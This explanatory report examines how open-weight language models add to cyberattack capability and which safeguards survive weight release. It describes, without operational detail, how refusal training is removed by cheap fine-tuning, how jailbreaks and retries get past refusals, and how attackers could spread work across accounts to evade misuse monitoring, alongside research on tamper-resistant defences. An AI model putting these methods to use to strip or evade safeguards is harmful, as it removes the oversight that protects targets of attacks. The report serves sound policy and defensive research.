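# Open-weight language models in autonomous cyberattack systems: capability uplift and the limits of safeguards

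## Open weights, closed models and the security terms needed

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose internal parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Chinese companies have released most of the strongest ones, and American and European companies have released others. These models can write software and work through long tasks with little supervision, so they can also help people break into computer systems. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. Developers, governments and security researchers disagree about how much such releases add to what attackers could already do. Following the dispute requires some vocabulary from both machine learning and computer security.

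### How training produces the weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, so the function runs once for each token of an answer. The general form of the function is public knowledge. The weights are the billions of numbers inside it, and their values determine whether the model produces useful text or gibberish.

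Training sets the weights in two phases. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was pretrained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to the company's model card, *GLM-5*. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Post-training uses far less data, made up of examples of good answers and tasks on which the algorithm rewards success, such as repairing a program until its tests pass. Developers also use this phase to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

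Post-training can make a model substantially more capable. Z.ai states in *GLM-5.3*, the model card for its August 2026 release, that the new model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain comes from post-training. One of those gains was in hacking ability, which Z.ai says "developed faster than we expected". Anyone who has the weights can continue this kind of training by fine-tuning the model.

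Pretraining takes most of the computation, as a rough calculation shows. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights, about 40 billion of which are used for any one token. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so training GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens took about 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²), or 7 × 10²⁴ operations. (Epoch AI, a research group, estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model of the same period, so the rule is not far off.) Producing text takes about two operations per active weight per token. Someone who downloads the weights can therefore generate a million tokens, enough for several novels, without repeating the pretraining. This takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, around one part in 85 million of the computation used for pretraining.

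### What a download contains and what it takes to run it

Most developers publish weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The repository record for *GLM-5.3* lists 141 weight files totalling about 756 gigabytes. The repository also contains a few small files: a configuration that describes the shape of the network, a tokenizer that converts text to tokens and back, a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins, a licence and the model card. It contains no training data or training code. Users can download it without requesting access.

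The model card lists 753 billion weights, which fits the size of the files, since the standard version stores nearly every weight in one byte. vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, gives a total of about 743 billion, 39 billion of them active. The difference is probably an extra layer that speeds up text generation, which some counts leave out.

To run the model, a user loads all of these weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. The model uses only a small share of the weights for each token, but that share changes from token to token, so all of them must be in memory. The GPUs also need memory for the text the model is processing. The amount of hardware needed depends on how precisely the weights are stored. The figures below come from vLLM and from *GLM 5.3*, the guide to SGLang, a rival program.

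| Version of GLM-5.3 | Approximate size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 1.5 terabytes | Two servers of eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, or one server of eight newer B300s |
| 8 bits (the standard download) | 756 gigabytes | One server of eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each |
| 4 bits for most weights (made by another company) | 465 gigabytes | A server with GPUs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation |

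An eight-GPU server is data-centre equipment, but cloud companies rent such machines by the hour. Running the model on a rented server still counts as self-hosting, because its developer, Z.ai, receives no copy of the requests or answers. Smaller models need much less hardware and are in high demand. The Italian company noze found in *GLM-5.3* that users downloaded the reduced "Flash" variant almost five times as often as the full model.

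Users can also alter the models they download. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 listed 37 versions with compressed weights and three with further training. It also showed 410,074 downloads in a month, but one company's servers may download the same files many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of people using the model.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed

A closed model's weights stay on the developer's machines. The user sends text over the internet, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and gets text back. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 work this way. The developer can log and filter the traffic and close accounts, but has none of these controls over a model that users download and run themselves.

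Some open-weight models are also sold as a service. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon sells access to its model Ergo through its cloud service and also lets customers download the weights. Other companies may also host open-weight models, and they can monitor their own customers if they choose. "Open-weight" therefore means that people can download a model's weights, though many still use such models through a service.

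"Open-source" is a stronger claim, though writers use it loosely. Strictly, it means that the developer has released the training code and the training data, or a good account of the data, under a licence that lets anyone use and change everything. Someone with all this could study how the model was made and, with enough money, rebuild it. *open ai models* (2026), from the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, classifies models by licence alone. It calls a model "fully open" if its licence is approved by the Open Source Initiative, as MIT and Apache are, and open-weight otherwise. By that definition, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released under the MIT licence, is fully open, but GLM-5.3 is not. Neither came with its training data, and neither is open-source in the strict sense.

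The GLM-5.3 licence follows the MIT text almost word for word, noze notes, but adds one condition for companies that sell access to models. Under this condition, which Brand and Lambert (2026) quote in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, a newsletter on open models, such a company must pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than 10 billion US dollars over twelve months. This binds a handful of very large cloud businesses. A licence works through courts and contracts, and a criminal group running the model on a rented server has little reason to care about either. For the risk of attacks, whether people can download the weights matters more than the licence terms.

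### Terms from computer security

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. For example, a document viewer might not check the length of a certain field, so an overlong field overwrites memory reserved for something else. An *exploit* is a program or input that uses the flaw, such as a document that runs the attacker's code when opened in that viewer.

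Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and scores on the two can improve by different amounts. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a vulnerability discovery benchmark, compared with 77.2 for GLM-5.2, and 54.4 on an exploitation benchmark, compared with 24.4.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix for it, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, used four zero-days in Microsoft Windows. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only those who install it. Microsoft patched one Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to spread through hospitals and companies that had not updated. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix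 becoming public and reaching users. It is dangerous because a careful reader can work out from the fix where the flaw was.

Evaluators commonly use two settings to measure hacking skill without harming anyone. In a *capture-the-flag exercise*, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness, and whoever produces the string has solved the task. The flag might be in the administrator's account on a mock website with a faulty login page. A *cyber range* is a simulated network. It might imitate a small firm, with staff laptops, a mail server and a database of invented customers, so that evaluators can test whether an attacker who starts from one laptop can reach the database.

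A cyber range resembles a real intrusion more closely than single puzzles do, because an intrusion is a sequence of steps. Attackers usually begin with reconnaissance, gain access to a first machine, obtain higher privileges, move on to other machines and then pursue their goal, such as stealing data or locking files for ransom. A model that solves single puzzles well may still fail partway through this sequence.

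### Who releases open-weight models, and why

As of early December 2026, the leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) describes it as a version of July's Kimi K3 with new post-training and about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as GLM-5.3. Moonshot presented the model on 23 October. It released the weights in the first days of November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

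For a long time, Alibaba offered its largest Qwen models only through its own service. By September 2026 it had published the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Brand and Lambert found the release surprising, though they judged the model weaker than others of its size. They also report that DeepSeek's move to the MIT licence with R1 led many Chinese developers to adopt similarly permissive terms in 2025. The newest DeepSeek version in Franzen's October comparison is V4.1-Flash-1017.

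Outside China, Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model the company developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open-weight models, including Large 4 from the French company Mistral. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than both on most of the public benchmarks in that comparison, some of which Amazon ran itself.

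Giving away an expensive model makes commercial sense if it brings in customers for something else. Z.ai's share price jumped when it opened the weights of GLM-5.2 in June. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) attributed the release to a wider effort by Chinese companies to win users driven away by rising American prices. Z.ai sells subscriptions to the same models at about a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans. Amazon says it released Ergo's weights because customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Amazon also tuned Ergo for the chips it designs and rents out, so it may well sell more computing time if Ergo becomes popular.

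The newer licences fit this reading. Kimi K3's licence requires anyone who runs a hosting or fine-tuning service on the model to sign a commercial agreement, which keeps rivals from freely reselling what Moonshot paid to train. According to Brand and Lambert, the leading Chinese developers are adopting more restrictive terms like these, while Google and Meta have moved to the standard Apache licence.

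Hacking ability has also begun to affect the timing and content of releases. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners (DeepLearning.AI, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November as a service only. The company said it would publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" but gave no date (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). On 2 December, Z.ai opened the model to all users of its API (IT之家, 2026, *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*).

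## Which safeguards are lost when weights are released

How much a developer such as Z.ai can achieve by strengthening a model's protections before release depends on whether those protections are part of the weights. A model's learned refusals are, so they come with the download. Nearly everything else a developer does to prevent misuse happens on its own computers or in its dealings with customers, so it isn't included.

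### What each safeguard depends on

Refusal training, a part of post-training, changes the model's weights, so every copy refuses requests as the original does, at least until someone modifies it.

A classifier is a second, usually smaller model that sorts text into categories. Developers use one to catch dangerous requests to the main model and another to catch dangerous answers from it. Both work only if whoever operates the computer running the main model sends the text through them. Usage monitoring also depends on who operates the computer. The developer records requests and answers and looks for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as an account that maps a company's network in the morning and asks for a way past its login page in the afternoon. When people run the model themselves, those records exist only on their own machines, if they keep any.

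Identity checks and account bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had a similar scheme in August. The business news site KrASIA reported that the company would at first limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users. The scheme stopped working when the weights were released, because anyone could then download them without approval. Account bans also fail, because someone who runs a private copy has no account to close.

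A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to repair or withdraw the copies people use. If a closed model has a weakness, the developer can change the weights or the filters, and the next request from any user goes to the repaired version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but users decide whether to install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. A developer can also withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 after the US government restricted who could use it. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the restriction. Neither Z.ai nor any government can suspend the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have since downloaded.

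| Safeguard | What it depends on | What remains when someone else runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The weights | The refusals, until the user changes the weights |
| Input and output classifiers | The computer that runs the model | Nothing, unless the user installs a classifier |
| Usage monitoring | The computer that runs the model | Nothing that the developer can see |
| Identity checks | Access | Nothing |
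| Account bans | Access | Nothing |
| Later fixes | The weights and the computer | A new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | Access to every copy | Nothing; the developer can only stop offering new downloads |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards in much the same way. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* groups monitoring, classifiers and bans as measures that require control over access. "Access" has a broader meaning there than in the table, but a developer who runs the model on its own computers controls access in both senses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on assessing open-weight models before release, describes the whole layer of deployment-time safeguards as "largely absent" for these models.

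Z.ai said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). The screening and monitoring systems protect Z.ai's own service but are not in the published repository, so people who download the model get only the training.

### The argument that users can remove every safeguard

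The claim that no safeguard reliably survives release rests on three premises:

1. Every safeguard lies either in the weights or around the model.
2. Safeguards around the model end when someone else runs it.
3. Whoever holds the weights can change the safeguards inside them, at a cost far below that of training.

If all three hold, a determined user doesn't have to put up with any safeguard in a released model.

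The first premise is nearly true by definition, though two things that people call safeguards, licences and missing knowledge, fit it awkwardly. A licence lies in neither place, but criminals can ignore it. If Moonshot's cuts to the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro worked, the protection is a missing skill, which does lie in the weights. Teaching a model a skill generally takes more data and computation than removing a refusal, so the third premise is least secure here. Researchers are also trying to make refusals harder to remove.

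An evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, illustrates the second premise. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the protections on Z.ai's service did not apply. CAISI added no filters of its own because it wanted to examine the model as a self-hosting user would find it.

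Whoever runs an open-weight model may be a responsible company that wants filters. Mistral recently released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank could put it around GLM-5.2 to keep customers from misusing its chatbot. Cloud companies could also ask who is renting their GPUs, which would bring back an identity check at a different point. But these protections depend on whoever runs or hosts the model. The developer can't impose them, and a criminal group with its own hardware will operate without them.

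Safety training is much easier to undo than the rest of a model's training. Pretraining gives a model its knowledge of programming languages, computer memory and the kinds of mistakes programmers make. Developers teach it to refuse requests late in training, using a comparatively small set of examples. The model learns from them roughly when to decline, but it keeps the knowledge it would have used to answer.

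Developers would not want to erase most of the knowledge a model could use in a cyberattack, because a model that doesn't understand, for example, how a program's memory becomes corrupted is bad at repairing the program. The weights therefore contain both the capability and the refusal behaviour, and someone who wants to undo the refusals only has to change that one behaviour and can leave what the model learned in pretraining alone. Research has shown that people who hold a model's weights can remove most of its refusals cheaply and with little loss of ability.

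*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's security researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals. The figures here come from *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a commentary on that work. Removing the refusals took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. The researchers estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards, and it did no worse on science questions. This suggests that the change left its general abilities intact, though science questions are only an indirect check on hacking skill.

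A rough calculation shows how small that cost is. Pretraining GLM-5, a model of nearly the same size, took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose that one GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for recent hardware. Pretraining then takes

7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds,

or about 4.9 million GPU-hours. At Anthropic's implied price of $2 per GPU-hour, the bill comes to almost $10 million. Removing the refusals took about one part in 2,200 of that computation. The true ratio is more lopsided still, since the estimate leaves out post-training, failed experiments and salaries.

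Most users don't need to pay even the $1,200, because one person can remove the refusals and post the modified model for everyone else. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Refusal training therefore does little against an unskilled attacker who is willing to search for a modified copy, although it is commonly defended as at least stopping people who lack the skill to remove it. It may well stop those who use a hosted service or download only the official version.

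Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and doesn't publish their weights, so it benefits if customers conclude that open weights are dangerous. But CAISI and AISI, neither of which sells models, also say that users can bypass an open-weight model's safeguards. CAISI states that self-hosting makes this possible however robust the safeguards are. AISI is slightly more cautious and calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for someone with the weights.

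### Weak safeguards are a separate complaint

Critics of open-weight releases often conflate two claims: that a particular developer released a model with weak safeguards, and that users could have removed any safeguards, however strong. An evaluator can test the first by checking what the unmodified model refuses, but testing the second requires changing the weights. The developer can fix weak refusals with more work, but users could still remove the improved ones unless someone finds a way to make refusals withstand changes to the weights.

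CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 concern the first claim, since CAISI left the model's own refusals in place. In one test, CAISI sent the model 30 requests about hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, and picked the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so even a successful one might have been little use to an attacker.

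In another test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent on ten tasks from ExploitBench. In this benchmark, a model receives a flawed build of the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, along with the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it or its filters began to block the work, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

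Judging by these results, the refusal training appears to have covered requests that state a harmful purpose, which the 30 requests did and the ten exploit tasks did not. Many security tasks are *dual-use*, meaning that attackers and defenders both have reason to do them. For example, an engineer may need a working exploit for the document viewer that fails to check the length of a field, in order to convince its maker that the flaw is serious. An attacker needs the same exploit to break in. The two requests can be worded identically and differ only in who is asking and who owns the target, neither of which is in the text.

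A model trained to refuse requests that state malicious intent will help anyone who doesn't state it. An attacker can also break a job into pieces that each look like ordinary maintenance. The developer could train the model to refuse all exploit work, but it would then also refuse engineers with legitimate work. OpenAI and Anthropic ask users of their strongest hacking models to register because an identity check supplies some of the information missing from the request. A self-hosted model has no reliable way to verify a user's claim to be a defender.

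Other tests of unmodified models support this. AISI reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of its short hacking tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a finished program functions, but that trying again a few times was enough to get past the refusals. Because a model's answers are partly random, it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a model refused half the time and each try were independent, it would refuse five times in a row in about 3% of cases. On a closed service, repeated attempts at a forbidden task would at least leave a record that the developer could act on.

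The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations during the tests.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. The results probably differ because SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, had no stated malicious purpose.

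SaferAI's comparison reflects more than the two companies' refusal training, because people can use Claude Opus 4.7 only through a service, where filters may block a request even if the model itself would answer. In its safeguard tests, CAISI deliberately ran the American models with their system-level safeguards on and GLM-5.2 with none, which fairly matches what an attacker would face in each case. But CAISI turned those safeguards off to reduce refusals when it measured the American models' capabilities, so a good part of those models' resistance to exploit work probably comes from the filters. Z.ai couldn't match that part by training GLM-5.2 to refuse more skilfully, because filters don't come with the weights.

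### What Anthropic's 64 to 100% measures

Anthropic's headline result for GLM-5.3 combines the effects of weak safeguards and removable ones. Fasano and colleagues report that attackers could bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks didn't succeed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, the range comes from three approaches, which the researchers tried 50 times each. The approaches differ in how much the attacker has to control.

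| What the attacker controls | How often GLM-5.3 complied | The same test on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the request | 64% | Claude refused |
| The running model | 92% | Impossible through Anthropic's API |
| The weights | 100% | Impossible, since Anthropic doesn't release them |

The 64% figure is the only one of the three that measures the safeguards as Z.ai shipped them, and the only one for which GLM-5.3 and Claude faced the same attack. The other two show what someone gains by having the model on their own machine. An attacker can't do the same to Claude from outside. This protection is a real advantage of keeping weights private, but it would exist even if Claude's refusal training were no better than Z.ai's.

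The 64% figure is also imprecise. It comes from 32 of 50 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. Other tasks might give quite different rates. Still, wording alone got past the refusals in most attempts, so on this evidence they were weak.

Anthropic went further and wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". That seems too strong for the unmodified model, which refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Z.ai had also spent two weeks on safety work before publishing the weights. Vonk suggests that both companies' accounts can be true, because the safeguards Z.ai added in those two weeks could be removed. This is reasonable, but it takes "meaningful" to mean "permanent", and no open-weight developer has been shown to meet that standard with refusal training alone.

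### Closed models fail too

Defenders of open-weight models can fairly reply that closed models' safeguards also fail. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If attackers can get what they want from a closed model, the advantage of weights they can alter is less clear.

The Next Web notes that the developer of a closed model can patch it once a jailbreak comes to light. The jailbreak passes through the developer's own computers, so it may leave a record, and the developer can then add a filter, retrain the model or close the account. But when someone removes the refusals from a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer can't see the change or repair that copy.

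Losing the provider's misuse detection matters more for long attacks than for single questions. Suppose a closed service has an independent 1% chance of detecting misuse in each message. An attacker who asks one question will almost always escape notice, but one who needs 300 messages, the limit in CAISI's exploit test, has only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of doing so. This figure is only an illustration, because real detection isn't independent from message to message and an attacker can spread the work over several accounts. Still, even a weak filter on a closed service has many chances to catch a long operation, and an attacker who self-hosts the model avoids all of them.

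Keeping a model's weights private gives its developer the means to respond to misuse, but the developer has to check its records and act on them. A company that rarely does so loses much of the advantage of a closed model. How well developers do this is an empirical question, and the answer varies between companies. FAR.AI's hundreds of jailbreaks also suggest that fixing one may leave many others.

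### Why a release is permanent

AISI says the options to monitor users, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model are "lost permanently" once the weights are released. Z.ai could delete GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, but this would only stop new downloads from that page. People who already have the files could still share them and use them, including on private systems that nobody outside can monitor.

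AISI lists permanence among the benefits of open weights, since users can depend on a model that the provider can't change or discontinue. A hospital that builds its record-keeping on GLM-5.2 doesn't have to worry that a government order will cut off its access, as one did for users of Claude Fable 5 in June. But a developer that gives the hospital this assurance also gives up the power to withdraw the model from criminals.

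Mistakes in testing are also more serious when a release is permanent. A developer can only evaluate a model with the tools available before release, and people may later find ways to make it more capable. If the developer then discovers that it underestimated the danger, it can tighten the filters on a closed model the same day, but it cannot take back weights it has released.

An article on the security policy site Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should instead focus on securing their own systems and those of businesses. The first claim is hard to dispute for weights that are already public. Decisions about the next model still matter, because every safeguard in the table is available while the weights are only on the developer's computers, and publishing the weights gives up most of those safeguards.

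## Whether safeguards can be made to survive modification

Ordinary refusals are easy to remove because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. Researchers have spent several years trying to build safeguards that are harder to remove, though they don't expect them to be permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make removal burdensome.

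Tamper resistance is the amount of data, computation and skill that someone with the weights needs to restore a capability the developer has blocked. It has an upper limit, because an attacker with the resources for pretraining could train an unprotected model instead. Researchers usually report tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps. In each step, software runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. This unit is crude because a step takes far more computation on a large model than on a small one, and the count leaves out the effort of collecting the examples.

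*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares evaluating these safeguards to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover explosives or longer attacks. A claim that a model resists tampering likewise means little until its makers state which attacks they tried and for how long.

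### Training a model to resist further training

In an early attempt, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They took a Llama 3 model from Meta with 8 billion weights and scrambled its internal processing of text on a dangerous subject, so that it did little better than guess when asked about it. Fine-tuning can quickly reverse that kind of change, so they then trained the model to resist it. In each of 750 rounds, the software simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, checked how much knowledge came back, and adjusted the weights from before the attacks so that the same attacks would recover less.

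In mathematical terms, the method looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_block(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L_block is small when the attacked model remains uncertain about dangerous text, and L_keep is small when the model, before any attack, still handles other text normally. The two λs balance these aims. When the researchers used an L_block that rewarded the attacked model for being wrong, the model learned to spoil only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding it instead for spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

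The researchers tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Blocked subject | Score with no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | Score on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
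| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

After the same attacks, models protected by rival methods scored about 42% on cybersecurity, close to the score of a model with no defence. TAR did much better, but it lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A version meant to protect refusals worked less well, and jailbreaks still succeeded 64% of the time after tampering, compared with about 73% for the ordinary model.

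### How results depend on the attacks tried

Qi and colleagues then retested the published biology version of TAR. They kept the original attack code and settings and ran each of three attacks five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. The original study had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered a score of about 45%. In the repeat runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score.

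The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the first team hadn't misreported anything. But a defence that looks strong on average can still fail against a patient attacker, who can keep trying and use only the best result. If an attack works one time in five and the attempts are independent, someone who tries five times has about a 67% chance of at least one success.

The results also depended on the training software used to run the attack and on the format of the test questions. An early version of the TAR-protected model scored 25% on the biology questions in the standard format and over 45% on the same questions in its usual chat format, so it still had knowledge that the standard format had not revealed. TAR's developers independently released a second version that fixed a fault in the training data, and its score no longer jumped in the chat format.

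The wider tests also revealed side effects that few developers would accept in a released model. The second version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school-level mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. It also complied with other kinds of harmful requests more often than the original model did.

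Later work has mostly confirmed the critique. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack, and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. This condition matters because a model whose abilities have been wrecked is of little use to an attacker. In every model, at least one attack pushed harmful compliance above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also applied seven published defences to three models, and none of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

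These tests concern refusals, so they don't show what happens when a model never had the dangerous knowledge. Most of the models were also small, with up to 8 billion parameters, though in preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion were about as easy to tamper with.

### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

If a model learns dangerous facts in pretraining, and later training only hides them, an obvious remedy is to remove the facts from the pretraining data. An attacker would then have to teach them to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the data and others on a version without text related to biological weapons.

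Their filter has two stages. A program searches every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and passes any with at least two to a small classifier, which assesses whether the content is a concern. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. For the main part of pretraining, the researchers used only the word list and discarded about 8% of the documents, accepting that many were harmless.

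They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still resisted relearning the filtered knowledge, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the post-training defences they used for comparison. They found no loss of ability outside biology.

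These results are considerably better than TAR's, but the attack was cheap. It ran for about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $70 at the $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, but they expect data to be the main obstacle. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests they drew on had cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

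Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts it never learned if they are supplied in the prompt, which matters a great deal for cyberattacks. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write biology questions from 1,000 paper abstracts, and then gave the tested models the abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

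### Where the numbers stand in late 2026

Casper and colleagues estimate that defences added after pretraining withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps at best in outside tests, although developers often report thousands or tens of thousands. Their survey largely reflects work up to 2025, but the *TamperBench* results give no reason to raise that estimate. Casper and colleagues also note that even an attack of several thousand steps may cost only tens of dollars.

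The newer progress is in pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression, which pushes the model away from predicting the unwanted text in extra steps between the ordinary training steps. To make a model with 1 billion weights predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of such papers as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models. Twenty times the computation of the $70 attack would still cost only $1,400. That estimate is rough because the $70 figure comes from a study that measured something different, but finding 20 times as much good text could be much harder than paying for the GPUs.

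Whether filtering works for models the size of GLM-5.3 is uncertain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studied models with up to 1.8 billion weights. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), it found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger models. That is encouraging, but GLM-5.3 has about 400 times as many weights as the largest model tested. Casper and colleagues raise the concern that larger models learn more from each example and so might need more thorough filtering. They also cite a test in which one filtering method had little effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

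Another approach confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training, so that the developer can delete them before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that the developer can then keep the complete model for trusted users. This would suit a company that wants to sell hacking capability to verified defenders and release the rest of the model openly, provided that hacking skill can be separated from the model's other abilities.

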